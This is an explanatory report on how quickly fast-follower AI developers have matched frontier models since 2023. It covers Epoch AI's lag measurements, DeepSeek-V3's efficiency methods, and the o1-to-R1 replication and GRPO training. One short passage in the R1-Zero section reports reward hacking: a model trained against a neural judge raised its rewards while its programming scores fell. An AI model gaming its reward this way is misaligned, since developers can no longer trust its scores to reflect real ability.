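# How fast frontier AI capabilities have reached fast followers since 2023

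## Leaders, followers and how a lag is measured

Since 2023, a few American companies have built the most capable AI models, and rivals in China, Europe and the United States have matched each advance some months later. Whether the leaders can stay economically ahead depends partly on how long this lag is, and estimates vary a good deal with how people measure it.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put China six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). General tests are weak evidence of cyberattack capabilities, so Amodei may still have been right. Moonshot also charged far less than the companies it was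 challenging, which led Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) to ask how long American developers can keep charging top prices. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks the cheaper models are already good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

### The companies and their models

The leaders are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Together they have held the frontier, meaning the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a table of record-setting models. As of September 2026, these three companies had set every record in the table since GPT-4 in March 2023.

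Their main products are closed models. A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and customers use the model through an app or a paid interface. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.

A fast follower reaches a capability soon after the leader, usually by learning from what the leader did. The followers covered here are Meta (Llama) in the United States, Mistral in France, and five Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI (GLM), and MiniMax. Most of them publish weights, though not consistently. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but in April 2026 Meta offered its Muse Spark model only through an interface. Open-weight models and Chinese models overlap heavily, but the two groups are not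 the same. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and OpenAI published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025.

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model gains most of its general knowledge by learning to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward, such as solving a mathematics problem correctly. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, measured in FLOP.

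A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers can train towards a public benchmark, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. A held-out benchmark guards against this by keeping its questions private.

### How a follower catches up

Followers mostly have less compute than leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Z.ai combined, as Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Ho asks whether a follower can make up for that by using its compute more efficiently. He sensibly counts a trick as helping a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader, since equal gains would leave a tenfold compute gap unchanged.

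A follower could pass the leader only by innovating itself. DeepSeek has invented efficient methods such as GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and scarce compute gives a company reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. But testing whether an idea works at scale requires experiments that use compute. Ho points out that modern language models, the scaling laws that guide their training, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. He thinks the compute-rich companies probably innovate faster.

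Copying ideas is easier. Researchers gossip, and they reconstruct methods from whatever the leader has made public. Knowing that something can work also helps a rival a lot, because it can then direct its effort there. Ho gives an example from biology, where a small academic team got close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. The team's system scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the history of language models as a similar cycle, in which one company jumps ahead and the others identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and close the gap. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would have to run its own training, which Ho estimates would take perhaps three months, and the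 leader would keep improving in that time.

A follower can also put a large number of questions to a rival's stronger model and train its own model on the answers. People call this distillation, although strictly the term means training on the full set of probabilities the stronger model assigns to its possible next words, which outside customers don't normally see. The amount of data can be modest. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, to pass on the skills of its R1 model to smaller models. The smaller the distilled model, however, the lower it scored. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (individual weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Ho guesses, on evidence he calls patchy, that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute. That would narrow a tenfold gap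 without closing it, and the follower would still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

Hiring from the leaders gives followers know-how that nobody has written down. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, for example. But people move in both directions, and the leaders pay more. According to Ho, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for purchasing power, pay at the two American companies is about twice as high.

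Theft, which Ho leaves out of his analysis, would be the quickest route. Someone who stole the leader's weights would have its model the same day, but not necessarily the skill to build the next one. Someone who stole code or training recipes would still have to train a model, much as if they had copied the leader's ideas.

The averages that follow measure how far behind the followers are. Explaining the lag requires other evidence, because benchmark scores don't show which of these routes a developer took.

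### Lag and capability gap

On a chart of capability over time, one line rises with the best closed model and a second rises below it with the best open-weight model. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, which is the time between the leader reaching a level and the follower reaching it. The vertical distance is the capability gap, which is the difference in score on a single date.

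The blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking lags in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is now, which is a forecast and depends on assumptions about future compute and talent. Nearly every published figure is backward-looking.

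Companies release models every few weeks or months, so leaders' and followers' scores both rise in steps, and a follower rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly. The analyst then has to measure the lag from either the leading model that scored just below the follower, which overstates the lag, or the one that scored just above, which understates it. Fitting a smooth trend through each set of releases avoids that choice but can hide a real break in the trend.

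### What an ECI point means

Measuring either distance over several years requires a scale that outlasts individual benchmarks, since models eventually get nearly everything right on the older ones. For this purpose, Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method. The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who took different tests.

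The model behind the index has three unknowns: the capability C of each AI model, the difficulty D of each benchmark, and a slope α for each benchmark that determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI combines them like this:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how sharply the expected score rises with capability. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. On ARC-AGI, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%, compared with 39% and 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty much better. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models that took several of the same benchmarks to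 place the rest on the same scale.

The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In principle, a ten-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If that conversion still holds, an eight-point gap means the leader can complete tasks about three times as long.

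Published scores change because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. Developers can also inflate their models' scores by training heavily towards public benchmarks.

### Epoch's lag estimate, step by step

For the first five months of 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated the open-weight lag day by day.

1. For a given day, they took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by then.
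2. They compared it with every model that had previously held the overall record.
3. To allow for noise they used a bootstrap. This means drawing benchmark scores at random from the full set, with some scores appearing more than once and others dropping out, then refitting the index on the reshuffled data. Repeating this many times gives a range of plausible scores for each model.
4. They counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier record-holder if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.
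5. They found the most recent date on which the record-holder was not significantly better by this rule. The days since then were the lag for that day.

They repeated this for every day from January 1 to May 28 and took the average.

The 5% rule favors followers, because a model that loses in 94 samples out of 100 still counts as level. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, with a score of 148.2. On central scores alone, the frontier passed that score on August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 came out with 150, so the lag was nearly six months. But if Kimi K2.5 beat the GPT-5 models in just over 5% of the samples, the comparison date would move to November 18, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would drop to about ten weeks. Limited testing also makes a follower look closer to the frontier, because the less certain a model's score is, the more easily it ties with a better model.

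Epoch AI calculated its other averages slightly differently. In an earlier estimate for open-weight models, published by Epoch AI in October 2025, Emberson averaged the horizontal distance over capability levels instead of over days. When comparing countries, Epoch AI treated two models within one ECI point of each other as equal.

| Comparison | Period | When the follower counts as level | Average lag |
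|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models against the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | No statistically significant difference | 3.5 months, reported as three |
| Open-weight models against the frontier | January to May 2026 | Ahead in at least 5% of bootstrap samples | Four months |
| Open-weight models against the frontier | January to May 2026 | Strictly higher central score | Six months |
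| Chinese models against American models | Since 2023 | Within one ECI point | Seven months, ranging from four to 14 |

The first two rows don't prove that the frontier is pulling away, because the 3.5-month figure has a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and four months is well within that range. The lag has also varied widely around the average. In the summer of 2024 the gap was zero, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

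The Chinese figure is higher partly because the one-point rule is stricter and partly because China did not always have the best open-weight model. When Llama 3.1 405B came out, it scored about 129, while the best Chinese model on the index, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, scored about 125. The 14-month maximum is the lag behind GPT-4, whose level no Chinese model reached until May 2024.

### Why eight points is not always seven months

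Edwards and Emberson also measured the capability gap for the first five months of 2026. It averaged 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

In Epoch's September 2026 analysis, a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, eight points take 0.57 of a year, or about seven months, compared with the headline lag of four months.

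Most of the discrepancy comes from the 5% rule. The eight points are the difference between central scores, with no allowance for ties, so the fair comparison is with the strict lag of six months. The remaining difference of one month is within the error, because at 14 points a year, the interval of seven to 11 points corresponds to a lag of six to a little over nine months.

The frontier's uneven pace may also contribute. In the September table, it gained only 0.3 points between August and October 2025, then nearly five more by December 11. From then until April 23, 2026, it rose at about 18 points a year, a rate at which eight points take just over five months. This explanation is weaker than it looks, though, because the May scores, from before Epoch refitted the index, give a rate of about 14 points a year for the same period.

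The conversion from points to months also changes with the era. Models without reasoning training improved by only six points a year, so an eight-point gap would have meant a lag of 16 months. If the leader speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of points behind will be fewer months behind.

### How the lag moves between releases

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, used a simpler method and a different scale, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a public closed model had matched or exceeded its score to the day the open model's weights became public. He made no allowance for statistical ties, so his rule resembles Epoch's strict version.

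On this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, whereas Epoch's method showed no lag. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, was 175 days behind.

The size of a lag depends heavily on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the start of December, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared, and it will keep growing by a day each day until one does. The lag is therefore shortest on launch day, which is one reason why Epoch's average over all days is longer than most of Raschka's launch figures.

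The length of the lag also depends on which kind of access counts. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted on October 23 that Moonshot was already selling access to the model, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. Customers who needed to run it on their own machines had to wait until 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level.

A backward-looking lag also doesn't reflect how far the leader has advanced since. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi. Kimi's lag would still have been 93 days if Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 400. Only the capability gap shows the size of a leader's latest jump, so the two measures are best read together.

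The lag varies by skill, and evaluators' estimates for the same skill also differ. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* overview gives six to seven months, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a UK AI Security Institute estimate of four to seven months.

### Public models only

All of these measures count only models that outsiders can use. Edwards and Emberson say their estimate may therefore understate the true lag, since leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had no official ECI score when scaling01 compared the two countries in July 2026. Edwards and Emberson add that the estimate may also be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers train harder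 for the public ones.

Followers also have unreleased models, and if both sides waited equally long before releasing them, the delays would cancel out. If leaders wait longer, the public figures understate the lag by the difference. scaling01 suspects that leaders do wait longer, and guesses that more thorough safety testing at American companies could add another month to the lag.

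## GPT-4: sixteen months to an open-weight match

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and other developers took about a year to match it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, also a closed model, passed GPT-4's ECI score by one point in March 2024. The first open-weight model to pass GPT-4's score was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released on July 23, 2024. That 16-month lag was much longer than the recent averages of three to six months.

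### The open-weight attempts

The table shows the main attempts, with scores and compute estimates that Epoch AI published in May 2026. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so that figure is an outside estimate.

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI score | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
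| Llama 2-70B | Meta | July 2023 | 113.1 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | November 2023 | 117.4 | 6.1 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | December 2023 | 117.7 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | April 2024 | 122.7 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | June 2024 | 125.7 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 129.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 181% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 16% |

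Meta's Llama 2-70B came out four months after GPT-4 and scored 13 points lower. Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, closed a third of that gap in November 2023, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B did about as well a month later. Neither model took more compute to train than Llama 2-70B, so the improvement must have come from better methods and data.

In 2024 the followers also used more compute. Meta trained Llama 3-70B with ten times as much compute as Llama 2-70B, and the new model came within four points of GPT-4. In June, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B fell a quarter of a point short of GPT-4 with less than half the compute of Llama 3-70B. Llama 3.1 405B then passed GPT-4 by three points, and DeepSeek-V3 passed it by seven.

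The 16-month figure is approximate, and anything from 13 to 16 months is defensible. Under the one-point rule that Epoch uses to compare countries, Qwen2-72B would count as matching GPT-4, which would cut the lag to just under 15 months. OpenAI also updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and the updated version scored only 121.8, which Llama 3-70B passed 13 months after GPT-4's original launch. The original GPT-4's score is also quite uncertain, with an interval from 121.5 to 134.0.

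### What observers expected

Partway through this period, some well-informed people thought open models were falling further behind. *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) is a conversation with Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, who host a podcast for AI engineers. It appeared in August 2024, but the speakers must have recorded it before that April, because they were still waiting for Llama 3. Wang said that no open model came close to GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022, and that "the gap is widening." He thought the large labs were pursuing major changes in model design, while developers with few chips made small improvements to known techniques.

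Fanelli expected open developers to do well with models of up to about 70 billion parameters but to struggle to beat GPT-4. Beating it would take a lot of money, compute, data and skilled people, as well as long experiments without quick results to attract contributors. Even Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, hadn't done it yet.

Epoch's scores, calculated later, suggest the gap was steady or narrowing. Llama 2-70B was 13 points behind GPT-4 in July 2023, and Mixtral was eight points behind in December. By then OpenAI had the improved GPT-4 Turbo. Epoch gives no score for Turbo's first version, but the April 2024 version was ten points ahead of Mixtral. Fanelli was right that beating GPT-4 could take a lot of compute, since Meta used more than OpenAI probably had. But he didn't foresee that Alibaba and DeepSeek would reach about the same level or higher with a small fraction of that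 compute.

### Two ways to pass GPT-4

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 1.8 times the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute and scored four points higher than Meta's model.

A common rule of thumb shows where the saving came from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, counting only the parameters that the model uses on that token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, and DeepSeek (2024) reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

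6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. By the same rule, Epoch's compute estimate implies that Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek used. So nearly all of the elevenfold difference in compute comes from the number of parameters each model uses per token. DeepSeek's other techniques mostly saved memory and time and did little to reduce the number of operations.

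### How DeepSeek-V3 saves compute, memory and time

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, more than Llama 3.1 405B, but it uses only 5.5% of them on any one token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Mixtral already had it, and according to a leak on Wang's podcast, so did GPT-4. In 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, each token goes through these steps:

1. A router calculates how well the token suits each of 256 experts, which are small neural networks within the layer.
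2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight process the token, along with one shared expert that processes every token.
4. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the chosen experts with higher scores.

This can go wrong if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, because the others then learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only the router's choice. After every training step, the bonus falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises for underloaded ones. When DeepSeek tested both remedies on a model with 229 billion parameters, the model scored 74.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with the bonus and 70.7% with the penalty.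 On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.2% with the bonus and 68.3% with the penalty.

Compressed attention memory makes the model cheaper to run. To produce each new token, a language model uses the earlier ones, and it stores numbers about each of them to avoid recalculating them. DeepSeek-V3 does this with 128 parallel attention "heads." With standard attention, each head would store two sets of 128 numbers per token, for a total of 32,768 in every layer. DeepSeek-V3 compresses these into 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position. It therefore stores 57 times less, which matters most for long texts.

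DeepSeek also sped up training by doing most of the multiplication with less precise 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed of multiplication. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so developers have to scale numbers to fit, and a single very large value can wipe out the detail in the others scaled with it. DeepSeek limited the damage by scaling numbers in small groups. It also used higher precision for running totals and for sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the routers. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of its level with 16-bit numbers.

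Spreading the experts over many machines also meant that tokens had to be sent between machines to reach them. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, this communication took about as long as the calculation. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit.

These techniques explain the model's low cost better than they explain its high score. DeepSeek compared DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B after pre-training alone and found them almost equal at predicting ordinary text. DeepSeek-V3 was clearly ahead in mathematics and code, scoring 61.6% to Llama's 49.0% on one set of competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training data, which probably explains some of that lead. Later in training, it also used answers from an early version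 of its reasoning model, R1.

### What the $5.6 million figure covers

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for its low training cost. DeepSeek calculated this cost by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
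| Later training, including reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

With 2,048 chips, the total comes to about 57 days of continuous work. At $3 an hour it would have cost $8.4 million.

The calculation covers only the final training of the model. DeepSeek states that it leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The published details allow a rough estimate of the compute for a few of these. To test one training method, DeepSeek trained two versions of a 229-billion-parameter model on 540 billion tokens each. By the six-operations rule, the pair took about 4% as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had tried out its expert design and compressed attention on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, which took about 30% as much compute as V3 by Epoch's estimate. The calculation also omits salaries and the cost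 of building the models that generated some of the training data. The $5.6 million is therefore roughly what repeating the training would cost someone who already had the data and knew exactly what to do.

Some of the missing research may have required little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that eight Nvidia H100 chips would have been enough to develop half of them. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, however, the compute required doubled each year.

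### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

DeepSeek also benefited from a general trend of better algorithms and data steadily reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability. People usually call this algorithmic progress, although data may matter more than the name suggests.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold each year. He gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because researchers often don't know how much compute a model took, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend.

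*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, gives a lower central estimate and shows how such a calculation works. It starts from a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this equation, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Llama models, since models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The estimates averaged 0.168 on the paper's own capability scale, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. At those rates, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold annual reduction, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold one. With statistical error included,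 the range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold.

Other estimates vary just as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of about three- or fourfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published figures from threefold to sixtyfold. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level falls after the first model reaches it. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, including Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

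The GPT-4 case supports the objection. Qwen2-72B almost matched GPT-4 with a seventh of the compute after 15 months, a reduction of about fivefold a year. DeepSeek-V3 needed less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute to reach its score only five months later, a reduction of about 300-fold a year. The second rate is so high because Llama 3.1 405B used far more compute than its score required by then, not because the field's methods improved that fast.

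### Better data and larger scale

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold annual improvement. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would compound to a factor of about a million, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models. Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on such synthetic data. Phi-4 scored 131 in December 2024, five points above GPT-4, with only 4% of GPT-4's compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The 4% doesn't include the compute behind the models that wrote the data, so part of the saving is due to whoever trained those models.

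Another part of the gain may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers replaced an older type of network with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute grows. In the paper's experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. But the researchers trained nothing larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, so the 88% figure is quite speculative. If they are right, a follower with little compute gains less than the leader from the same idea.

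### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and can't get more. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, the follower can reach the leader's present level in a year. It would take about seven months at the fast end of Ho's range and more than three years at the slow end.

The leader can use the better methods too. In the formula above, the methods raise b for both companies, so the follower stays behind by k × ln(10). If the methods help more at larger scale, the follower falls further behind.

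DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 by seven points with a sixth of the compute, but it was still almost ten points behind OpenAI's o1, which came out the same month. OpenAI had moved the frontier by training models to reason, and DeepSeek needed to master that method to catch up.

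## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: copying a training idea in about four months

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. It was the first well-known reasoning model, and OpenAI kept most of its training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days later, with its weights and a paper explaining how to train it. The next day, in the Interconnects article *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, Nathan Lambert called R1 the true replication of o1.

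Four months is much shorter than the 16 it took to match GPT-4, but the lag depends on which releases are compared. The version of o1 that DeepSeek compared with R1 dates from December 17, only 34 days before R1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that DeepSeek had also shown an early version of R1 in November, about two months after o1-preview.

### What OpenAI gave away

Researchers call a reasoning model's written working its chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had improved o1's chains of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning. The model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when stuck. Three of o1's developers, El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo (2024), discussed the same ideas in a public talk in October.

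OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's scores on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The scores rose smoothly as OpenAI put more compute into reinforcement learning and as it let the model think for longer. With one attempt per question, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 9.3%, o1-preview scored 44.6%, and the full o1 scored 74.4%. OpenAI had not yet released the full o1.

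From this, a rival could infer that reinforcement learning had produced the jump and that more of it would help. It could also see that a single long chain of thought was enough for a high score. Other details may have been less helpful. OpenAI got its best AIME result, 93%, by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers, but DeepSeek did not need a similar method.

OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, rewards, questions or compute used to train o1. It published a few complete chains of thought but showed users only summaries, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. Rivals therefore couldn't simply collect o1's reasoning and train on it. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it gathered contained some.

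### Why it helps to know that an idea works

When an experiment fails, researchers have to decide whether the idea is wrong or they have carried it out badly. Suppose a company gives an idea a 20% chance of being workable, and even a workable idea fails 70% of the time on any one attempt because of bugs or poor settings. After three failures, the chance that the idea is workable has dropped to about 8%:

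(0.2 × 0.7³) / (0.2 × 0.7³ + 0.8) ≈ 0.08

The company might sensibly give up. But if a competitor has already made the idea work, the company should keep looking for its own mistake after the same three failures. The numbers are invented, but they show how an announcement can save time without revealing technical details.

OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so it probably spent longer looking for the method than DeepSeek did, but it is hard to say how much of DeepSeek's speed came from o1. DeepSeek had already invented its reinforcement learning algorithm, and by December it had a strong base model in DeepSeek-V3. Ege Erdil, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, thinks the base model was most of the difficulty. Many other groups tried to replicate o1 from the same public hints. According to the Synthesis AI blog, one attempt to build a reasoning model,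 described in a series of three papers, found that simple distillation worked well.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning with checkable answers

DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero. Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped this stage because they suspected that human examples would limit the methods the model could discover. They took the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 and told it only to write its reasoning first and its answer second. Each training step then worked like this:

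1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in total.
2. A program gave each answer a reward for being correct and another for following the required format.
3. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
4. It adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. Each question needed an answer that a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. The later version in the journal *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming questions, 22,000 science questions and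 15,000 logic questions. The mathematics questions include no proofs, because they are hard to check automatically.

DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. This happened when DeepSeek used such a judge to reward helpfulness. The rewards kept rising while the model's programming scores fell.

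### How GRPO turns rewards into training

The algorithm in steps 3 and 4 is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It calculates an advantage A for each answer, which measures how much better that answer did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose the model writes four answers to a question and only the first is correct. Ignoring the format reward, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

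| Answer | Reward | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 | −0.58 |

Training makes the first answer more likely and the other three somewhat less likely. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four were correct or all four were wrong, every answer would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

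This is one reason the base model matters. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right. If it solves the question only 1% of the time, that chance drops to 15%, and the model learns nothing from most groups of 16.

As safeguards, GRPO also limits how much credit a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability and applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps so that the model could change a lot over the full run.

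The usual alternative to GRPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the final reward while an answer is still incomplete. That network is often about as large as the model, and the prediction is especially hard when the model may later reverse its reasoning. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In the *Nature* version, DeepSeek compared the two on a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it needs less compute and is easier to run.

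### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It scored 86.7% when DeepSeek had it answer each question 16 times and took the most common answer. Its answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times more frequent as it learned to check its work.

Pre-training clearly contributed to this behavior, although Guo and colleagues describe it as emerging from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3's training data included mathematics and code with written-out reasoning, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to produce the ones that worked.

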